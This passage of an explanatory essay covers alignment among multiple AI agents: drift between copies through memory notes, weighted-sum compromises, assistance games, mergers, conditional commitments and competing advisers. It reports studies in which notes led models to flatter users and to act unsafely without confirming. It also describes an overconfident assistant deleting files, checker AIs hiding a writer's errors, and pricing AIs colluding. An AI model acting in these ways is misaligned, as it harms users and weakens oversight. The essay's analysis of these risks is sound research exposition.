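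If he thinks he will finish tomorrow with probability $q$, starting today is worth $7q - 3$, so he starts only if $q$ is above about 43 per cent. If he is more pessimistic, he doesn't start. The next day he has nothing to finish, so he doesn't work then either, just as he expected. He never discovers that finishing would have gained him 7 once the first day's work was done.

A mathematical model from 2026 treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game who share one reward. Each self does the best it can, given what it expects later selves to do. The selves may still settle into a poor routine, because each expects its successors to punish any departure from it. As with Omar, the later selves might not punish a departure if one occurred.

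The researcher who built the model conjectures that a stable self-image could provide the missing trust. A recovering alcoholic who thinks of herself as sober doesn't need to work out what her future selves will believe about one another. But a self-image can also preserve a bad routine. Someone proud of working hard may feel too guilty to go to bed early after an unproductive day, and then be too tired to work well the next day.

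### How copies drift apart

Two copies of an AI system may start out fully aligned, but their goals can diverge if they keep learning from different users. Suppose two copies of a shopping assistant begin by giving equal weight to low prices and fast delivery. One serves patient bargain hunters and shifts to 70 per cent price and 30 per cent speed, while the other serves people in a hurry and shifts to the reverse weights. If price and speed vary independently and over equal ranges, the copies' individual alignment falls from 1 to about 0.63.

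Copies can also diverge while their weights stay fixed, if each keeps its own notes. *Model Medicine* calls this agent differentiation and compares it to how cells with the same genome develop into different types.

*Model Medicine* (2026) gives the example of a main agent that keeps lasting memory files and a helper with the same weights that keeps none.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how much such notes can affect a model's later behaviour. They gave AI models a harmless first session, let them write notes, and then set them a different task in a new session. In some first sessions, the user described a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through. With notes from those sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, compared with about 1 per cent without notes. In other first sessions, the user asked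 for kindness after a painful event. With those notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem 55 per cent of the time when it was the weaker of two, up from 21 per cent.

So a copy of Opus 4.7 with the first kind of note and a copy without it would disagree about more than half of the sound arguments. They may still both want to help the user, while only one believes that this user wants harsh criticism. One could test this by telling both copies exactly what kind of feedback the user wants this time. If the disagreement disappeared, the note had probably changed the copy's beliefs rather than its goal.

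Notes can also change what copies are able to do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task. Every hour they reset the island and each agent's context but kept the agent's files. Twelve agents recorded a way of combining jumping with moving. The thirteenth never did and never reached a raised platform. It spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground, such as a clock and a butterfly.

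In later tests, deleting an agent's notes on a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, and deleting a false belief improved its performance. The thirteenth agent may have developed different interests, or it may have made patterns because it didn't know how to climb. Giving it the missing note would help tell these explanations apart.

Memory is only part of what makes such agents differ. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society that included one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. The researchers gave this agent's memories to an ordinary agent, and gave it an ordinary agent's memories. In both cases, the behaviour fell between that of the two original agents.

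### What to check again, and when

The events below can each undo an earlier result, so they are better prompts for a new check than a fixed date.

| When | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Money, time or control becomes scarce | Compatible goals may now exclude each other | Ask each agent to choose among the outcomes that are still possible |
| One agent becomes able to block the other, or starts planning further ahead | It may now gain by limiting the other's options | Test it in a situation where blocking would pay |
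| The agents start to compete although their goals seem the same | Their estimates of each other may differ | Give both the same estimates and see whether they still compete |
| A delayed reward becomes available at once | An agent with present bias may abandon its plan | Ask for its preferences again at that moment |
| A copy has written new notes | Its beliefs, abilities or goals may have changed | Give both copies the same cases, with and without their notes |
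| A copy has had further training | Its goals may have changed | Compare the two agents' preferences from the beginning |

After an agent writes new notes, the test cases should resemble the work it will do next. Liang and colleagues had users tell agents not to keep asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. With notes from those chores, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in about 80 per cent of simulated high-stakes tasks that called for checking with the user, compared with under 1 per cent without notes. Reading the notes cannot replace such a test, because ratings of how broadly the agents had worded them did not consistently predict unsafe actions.

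## Choosing what AI agents should share

The tests so far apply to agents that already exist. Someone building a group of AI agents can determine many of the answers in advance by choosing which objective each agent pursues and what it can find out about the others. Giving all the agents the same objective doesn't always serve the people who use them, even though it is the obvious choice.

### One objective for every agent

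Two flatmates, Asha and Bea, use several AI agents to plan a holiday together. They value the options as follows:

| | Beach | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Bea | 0 | 10 | 6 |

No agent can be fully aligned with both women, but all the agents could pursue the same compromise. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the compromise must take a particular form if two conditions hold:

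- Utility functions can represent each person's preferences over gambles, and the compromise's preferences too.
- Whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the compromise.

The compromise is then a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

$$W(x) = w_A\,u_A(x) + w_B\,u_B(x) + c .$$

The second condition means that $W$ depends only on how well each person does. All three functions also assign a gamble the average value of its outcomes. So if a gamble is halfway in value between two outcomes for both women, it must also be halfway for $W$, and only a weighted sum guarantees this. If $W$ must also increase whenever a change helps one person and harms nobody, the weights can all be positive.

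With weights of one half each, the beach and the mountains are worth 5 and the city is worth 6, so the agents book the city. If Asha's weight rises above 0.6, they book the beach. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and they can't be derived from the women's utilities, because the sizes of utilities don't show who cares more.

All agents that maximise $W$ are fully aligned with one another. But with equal weights, each agent's individual alignment with either woman is only about 0.33, barely above the score for unrelated utilities.

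The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum ignores fairness. Suppose the city is fully booked. With equal weights, $W$ gives the beach, the mountains and a coin toss between them 5 each. Many people would prefer the toss, because it gives each woman a chance of getting her choice. A weighted sum can never rank a toss above both of its results. A designer who cares about this kind of fairness could treat "the beach after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "the beach because Asha insisted", or give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

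### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) studies one machine that serves several people with different beliefs.

Suppose two farmers, Greta and Hugo, share a harvesting robot, and each wants it in their own field. Greta thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that next week will be wet, while Hugo thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If they toss a coin for the robot, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. If they agree that it will go to Greta after a wet week and to Hugo after a dry one, each thinks they have an 80 per cent chance of getting it, so both prefer this deal to the coin toss.

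Desai and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Consider any plan that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off. As the machine observes the world, its weight on each person is proportional to

$$\text{starting weight} \times \text{probability the person gave to what has happened}.$$

If the farmers start with equal weights, a wet week leaves Greta with 80 per cent of the total weight. If they repeat their forecasts for the following week and it is wet again, her share rises to 94 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.8 is sixteen times 0.2 × 0.2. Influence shifts towards whoever predicts better, regardless of who needs the robot more.

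Both farmers would accept the plan beforehand, but after two wet weeks Hugo would want to cancel it. They could avoid the problem by comparing their evidence first, since farmers who agree on a forecast have nothing to bet on. The rule can also lead copies of the robot to favour different farmers. Unless the copies pool their records, one that has seen two wet weeks favours Greta, while one in a drier valley favours Hugo.

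### One reward for a team

In reinforcement learning, engineers can give a whole team of agents the same reward, so that no agent can gain reward at another's expense. But a shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. Suppose one warehouse robot has learned to deliver parcels while a second is still clumsy and keeps getting in its way. The team's reward goes up whenever the clumsy robot stands still, so that robot may learn to do nothing. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem.

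A common remedy is to reward each robot for the difference it makes, meaning the team's deliveries minus what the team would have delivered if that robot had done nothing. If two trained robots deliver 10 parcels when both work, 7 when only one works, and none otherwise, each robot's reward is 3 when both work.

| | Team delivers | First robot's reward | Second robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10 | 3 | 3 |
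| Only the first works | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Only the second works | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the reward gives both robots a reason to work, because each earns more by working whatever the other does. But the first robot gets 7 when the second is idle and only 3 when both work, so it would gain by stopping the second from working. The robots were fully aligned under the team reward, and now their individual alignment is about 0.14. This does no harm if they can't interfere with each other, but a designer should check that before dividing the reward.

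### A machine that pursues a payoff it doesn't know

Often nobody can write down what a person wants. Assistance games suit this case because the machine shares the person's payoff but doesn't know it at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why such a machine may accept correction.

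Suppose an assistant could delete a folder of blurry photos. This is worth 6 to the owner if she no longer wants them and −4 if she does, and the assistant considers these equally likely. It has three options:

| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Delete the photos at once | 1 |
| Leave them alone | 0 |
| Ask first | 3 |

Asking is best because she will allow the deletion only if it is worth 6 to her. The assistant wants whatever she wants, so it has a reason to let her stop it. That reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $3 - 5e$, and deleting at once is better when $e$ is above 40 per cent.

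The assistant's reason to ask also weakens as it grows more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that she doesn't want the photos, deleting them is worth 5.5 and asking is worth 5.7, so it will delete them without asking if the question would waste time worth more than 0.2 to her. That is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if its designers never allowed for people who treasure blurry photos, it may become confident and wrong, and then ignore her because it believes it is acting for her good.

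An assistance game aligns one machine with one person, so if Asha and Bea each have a perfect assistant, the assistants disagree about the beach exactly as the women do.

### Merging into one decision-maker

Agents with different objectives can sometimes gain by becoming a single agent. In the quality game, two separate agents lower their quality in response to each other until both reach 0. A single agent that ran both parts of the service and valued both payoffs equally would choose a quality of 7 for each part.

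Whether two agents would both accept a merger depends on what they want. Suppose they have 10 units of computing time to divide, and the merged agent will maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

| How each values computing time | Equal weights | Weights of 60 and 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | Any division is equally good | 10 and 0 |
| Value grows with the square root of the time | 5 and 5 | 6.9 and 3.1 |

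In the first row, a slight difference in weight leaves one agent with nothing. The agents could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would want to leave. In the second row, each extra unit matters less than the last, so both get a share and a merger is easier to accept.

The agents also need to trust the result. They could build a successor together, check its code at every stage, and then hand over their resources to it. This works best when the code contains an explicit utility function. If the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret, they learn little about its goals by watching it being built. Each agent also has an incentive to misrepresent its preferences before the merger, for example by pretending that anything less than 8 units would be a disaster.

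A merger leaves only one agent, so there are no longer two to compare. The agents could instead adopt the same weighted sum and stay separate, each with its own memory and controls. They would then be fully aligned.

### Might advanced AIs converge on the same goals?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that advanced AIs might rewrite their own goals in this way. An AI normally has a reason to keep its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. But a change may serve those goals if other agents can see it and will treat the AI better as a result.

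One example is an alliance between an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both switch to a utility function that weights the two products equally. Suppose each expects 40 units of its favourite product if they remain rivals and 60 if they join forces. Each then gains from the switch by its old goals, and the two end up with identical preferences.

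The alliance can later go badly for one of its members. In the story, a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless the allies adopt its goals. Suppose a war would leave 30 units of each product, while surrender would leave 80 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies' shared function values war at 30 and surrender at 40, so both surrender, and the AI that originally wanted only paperclips agrees to hate them.

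Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have protected itself by refusing any later change that was worse by its original goals. That would have blocked the surrender but brought back a disagreement, since the thumbtack AI would have wanted to accept the later change. This protection might also make an ally less willing to trust the original change.

The paper goes on to consider a *hyper-competitive* environment, which meets four conditions:

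- Many AIs compete for the limited resources they need to survive.
- Any AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

An AI that gave more weight to being a reliable ally, and less to paperclips, would win more partners and resources. Competitors that didn't copy it would die out. Eventually the survivors would give nearly all their weight to influencing other agents, and might have almost the same utility function. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition, which reduces firms' profits to zero.

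They call this convergence only a possibility, and give several reasons for doubt. Different surroundings may favour different goals. A mixture of goals may also be stable. For example, suppose two passive AIs get 2 each when they meet, two aggressive ones get 0 each, and an aggressive AI gets 4 against a passive one, which gets 1. If a share $q$ of the population is aggressive, the average payoffs are

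$$\text{aggressive: } 4(1-q), \qquad \text{passive: } q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q .$$

These are equal when $q$ is two thirds. If more AIs than that are aggressive, the passive ones do better, so neither type takes over. Convergence might also undermine itself, because AIs with the same goals could coordinate more easily, and the fourth condition would then fail.

The most important doubt is whether AIs with "the same utility function" would have the same preferences. Miller and colleagues note that a shared goal such as making paperclips would help the AIs cooperate, but that individual survival would make them rivals. If every AI converges on "I survive", their preferences conflict even though the formula is the same, as with the two copies of the trading program. Competition for survival seems more likely to favour this kind of goal than an impersonal one. So the argument gives little reason to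 expect full alignment, even if all its conditions are met.

### Different goals and a binding deal

Designers can also leave the agents' goals different and help them make deals. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have their last $10,000 to donate. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other town. In thousands of units, with the first fund's payoff listed first, the results are:

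| | Second fund gives to climate | Second fund cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|
| **First fund gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **First fund cleans its streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund does better by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, so both get 30 when they could have had 40.

A *conditional commitment* solves this. Each fund binds itself to the rule "I give to climate if the other fund is bound by this rule, and otherwise I clean my streets". Each gets 40 if both commit, but if one refuses, both clean their streets and get 30, so neither gains by refusing. Each would still prefer the other to give to climate alone. They cooperate even though their individual alignment over the four outcomes is only about 0.05, close to complete opposition.

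The rule needs someone to enforce it. If AI systems manage the funds, they might enforce it themselves by reading each other's code. The simplest program that does this cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, neither can gain by submitting anything else. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this is fragile. Each fund's AI may need code about its own town, and even a small difference would end the cooperation.

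In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. With a probability of 1 per cent it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates at random. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate. Chains are 100 long on average, and about 5 per cent are longer than 300. A fund that always cleaned its streets would get 50 in the 1 per cent of cases where the program cooperated unconditionally and 30 in the rest, for an average of 30.2, well below 40.

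Simulation needs only a working copy of the other program, so it could in principle work for a neural network that nobody can interpret. But each fund would have to be sure that the copy was the program the other fund was using. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that these results assume that rational designers choose the programs, and that the results don't explain how an AI could learn to cooperate like this on its own.

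If the funds donated every year, they might not need to read any code. Each could give to climate until the other failed to, then switch permanently to cleaning its own streets. Cheating would gain a fund 10 now and lose it 10 in every later year. If a payoff counts $\gamma$ times as much for each year it is delayed, cooperation is stable when $\gamma$ is at least one half. But small changes in conditions can have large effects. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe simulations in which players on a social network pass on news of bad behaviour. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation fell suddenly from all the players to none.

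### Competition between misaligned AIs

Giving AIs different goals can even benefit someone none of them is trying to serve. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who consults several AIs before she acts. Each AI has its own preferences about what she does, and each provider sets rules in advance for how its AI will converse. The user knows all these rules and makes the best use of them.

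The main assumption is that some mixture of the AIs' utility functions is close to the user's:

$$\left|\; \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y) \;\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $a$ is her action, $y$ is the true state of the world, $U_i$ is the utility function of AI $i$, and $u$ is hers. The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The inequality must hold for every action and state, so $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the mixture.

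They give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one manufacturer's drugs. To put numbers on this, suppose there are two drugs, and the values of prescribing them are:

| | Doctor | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs drug A and gets A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Patient needs drug A and gets B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Patient needs drug B and gets A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Patient needs drug B and gets B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

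The first AI always wants the doctor to prescribe A, and the second always wants B. Yet the average of their numbers equals the doctor's number in every row, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.

Suppose 60 per cent of patients need drug A, and only the AIs can tell which patients those are. If both AIs stay silent, the doctor always prescribes A. If either AI tells her the truth, she always prescribes the right drug.

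| | Doctor | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AIs stay silent | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| One AI reveals the truth | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The first AI would prefer silence, but the second gains by speaking, so silence is not an equilibrium. If the second AI exaggerated the need for B, the first would gain by telling the truth.

The general proof uses the same idea:

1. In an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to the conversation that a perfectly aligned AI would have with the user.
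2. So the weighted average of the AIs' utilities wouldn't rise if one of them switched.
3. That average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's utility, apart from a constant, so the switch can't benefit her by more than $2\varepsilon$.
4. After the switch she would do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. So she is already within $2\varepsilon$ of that.

Step 2 requires that the result be the same whichever AI switches. This is true if a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user which action is best, or if she tries out all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. The second case requires no further assumption about what she can learn.

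Collina and colleagues tested how easily a mixture can match someone's preferences. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's. They reworded its instructions in 100 ways to produce 100 imperfect imitations. The best mixture had about half the squared error of the best single imitation. For films, where the targets were average human ratings, the best mixture reduced the error by 71 per cent. A simple average did worse on films than the best single AI, so the weights matter. But the theorem holds as long as suitable weights exist, even if nobody knows them.

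They also calculated equilibria for small markets with up to six AIs. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second AI already helped her substantially.

These tests support the mathematics, but the setting is far from a real market. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the providers would have to find an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and that the user would have to draw the right conclusions from everything the AIs told her. The model also has only one kind of user.

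The mixture assumption fails when all the AIs share a bias. Suppose every adviser overvalues prescribing a drug by 0.2 relative to prescribing none. Any mixture of their utilities then approximates the doctor's with an error of at least 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than 0.2. Companies that train their models on similar data, or that all profit from keeping users online, could easily share a bias, and adding a sixth company with the same bias wouldn't help.

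### The case for managed misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI is impossible. In response, they propose "managed misalignment", in which designers would deliberately give agents different objectives, such as following rules or seeking novelty, so that no single agent could dominate.

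Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, base their proof on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program, and build an AI agent that simulates it.
2. Design the agent so that its outputs settle down if the simulated program stops, and keep changing if it doesn't.
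3. A general method for telling whether agents' outputs settle down would then also solve the halting problem.
4. So there is no such method.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that no single method works for all agents, not that alignment is impossible. A method might still work for a particular agent or a well-designed class of agents. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), which also applies computability theory to alignment, recommends building models with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align arbitrary ones.

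Outputs can also become stable without being aligned. An agent that recommends drug A to every patient has stable outputs but may serve its users badly. Two agents can also be aligned even if nobody can prove it. The two route planners, for example, could have identical preferences even if no general test could confirm it.

The case for diversity needs other evidence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates with two groups of models and analysed 1,029 comments. In one group, a human expert tried to change the opinions of proprietary models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the other, two open models were instructed to provoke the rest. The open models changed their opinions more often and covered a wider range of ideas, which the researchers interpret as resilience.

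But the debates measured changes of opinion, and nobody tested whether the more varied group prevented any harm. An agent that a hostile partner can easily persuade may be more dangerous as well as more flexible. The two groups also faced different provocateurs, so the comparison can't show whether the models or the provocateurs caused the difference.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also state without proof that the chance of all agents becoming harmful falls exponentially with their number if their objectives are independent. If each of three agents has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Diversity therefore helps when the good agents can restrain a harmful one, but increases the risk when one harmful agent can do the damage alone.

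### Collusion and shared errors

Agents that are fully aligned with one another can still work against the people who employ them. Suppose a bank has one AI write financial reports and another check them, and both want as many reports as possible to pass. The checker has no reason to expose the writer's mistakes. The bank could offer it a reward for each mistake it finds, but this would work only if the checker cared about the reward, and then the two AIs would no longer want exactly the same things.

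Giving agents different goals doesn't rule out collusion either. If "gives to climate" in the charity example is replaced with "charges a high price", and "cleans its streets" with "charges a low price", the payoffs could describe two shops whose pricing programs read each other's code and agree to overcharge customers. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention collusion between pricing algorithms as a case where cooperation between AIs is unwelcome, and add that some approaches to AI safety rely on AIs competing. So tools that help agents keep agreements should come with limits on what the agents may agree to do.

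If both of the bank's AIs were fully aligned with the bank, neither would deliberately hide a mistake, but they could still make the same one. Suppose the writer makes a serious error in 5 per cent of reports. If the checker independently catches 90 per cent of these errors, they get through in 0.5 per cent of reports. Now suppose both AIs are copies of one model, and half of the writer's errors come from a false belief that the checker shares. The checker misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, so errors get through in 2.75 per cent of reports.

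A designer can reduce shared errors without giving the agents different goals. The checker could be a different model, use other sources, or read the report without the writer's reasoning. Different goals are useful mainly in case the designer has failed to align the agents with the people they serve. But if the two agents have different preferences, at least one of them is slightly misaligned with the bank.

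### Matching the choice to the situation

| Situation | What the agents should share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person or body has a goal that designers can state | That goal, in impersonal terms | The stated goal leaves something out |
| Nobody can state what the person wants | The person's own payoff, which the agents learn by asking and observing | The agents become certain too early |
| Several people accept a compromise | One weighted sum, with weights that the people agree on | Unfair results, or bets between people with different beliefs |
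| Several people want to keep their own agents | The means to make and verify conditional commitments | The agents make deals against outsiders |
| The user can't trust any single provider | As little as possible, so that their biases differ | A bias that all the providers have |
| One agent checks another's work | The employer's goal, but different models and sources | Shared errors, or collusion if the goal is wrong |
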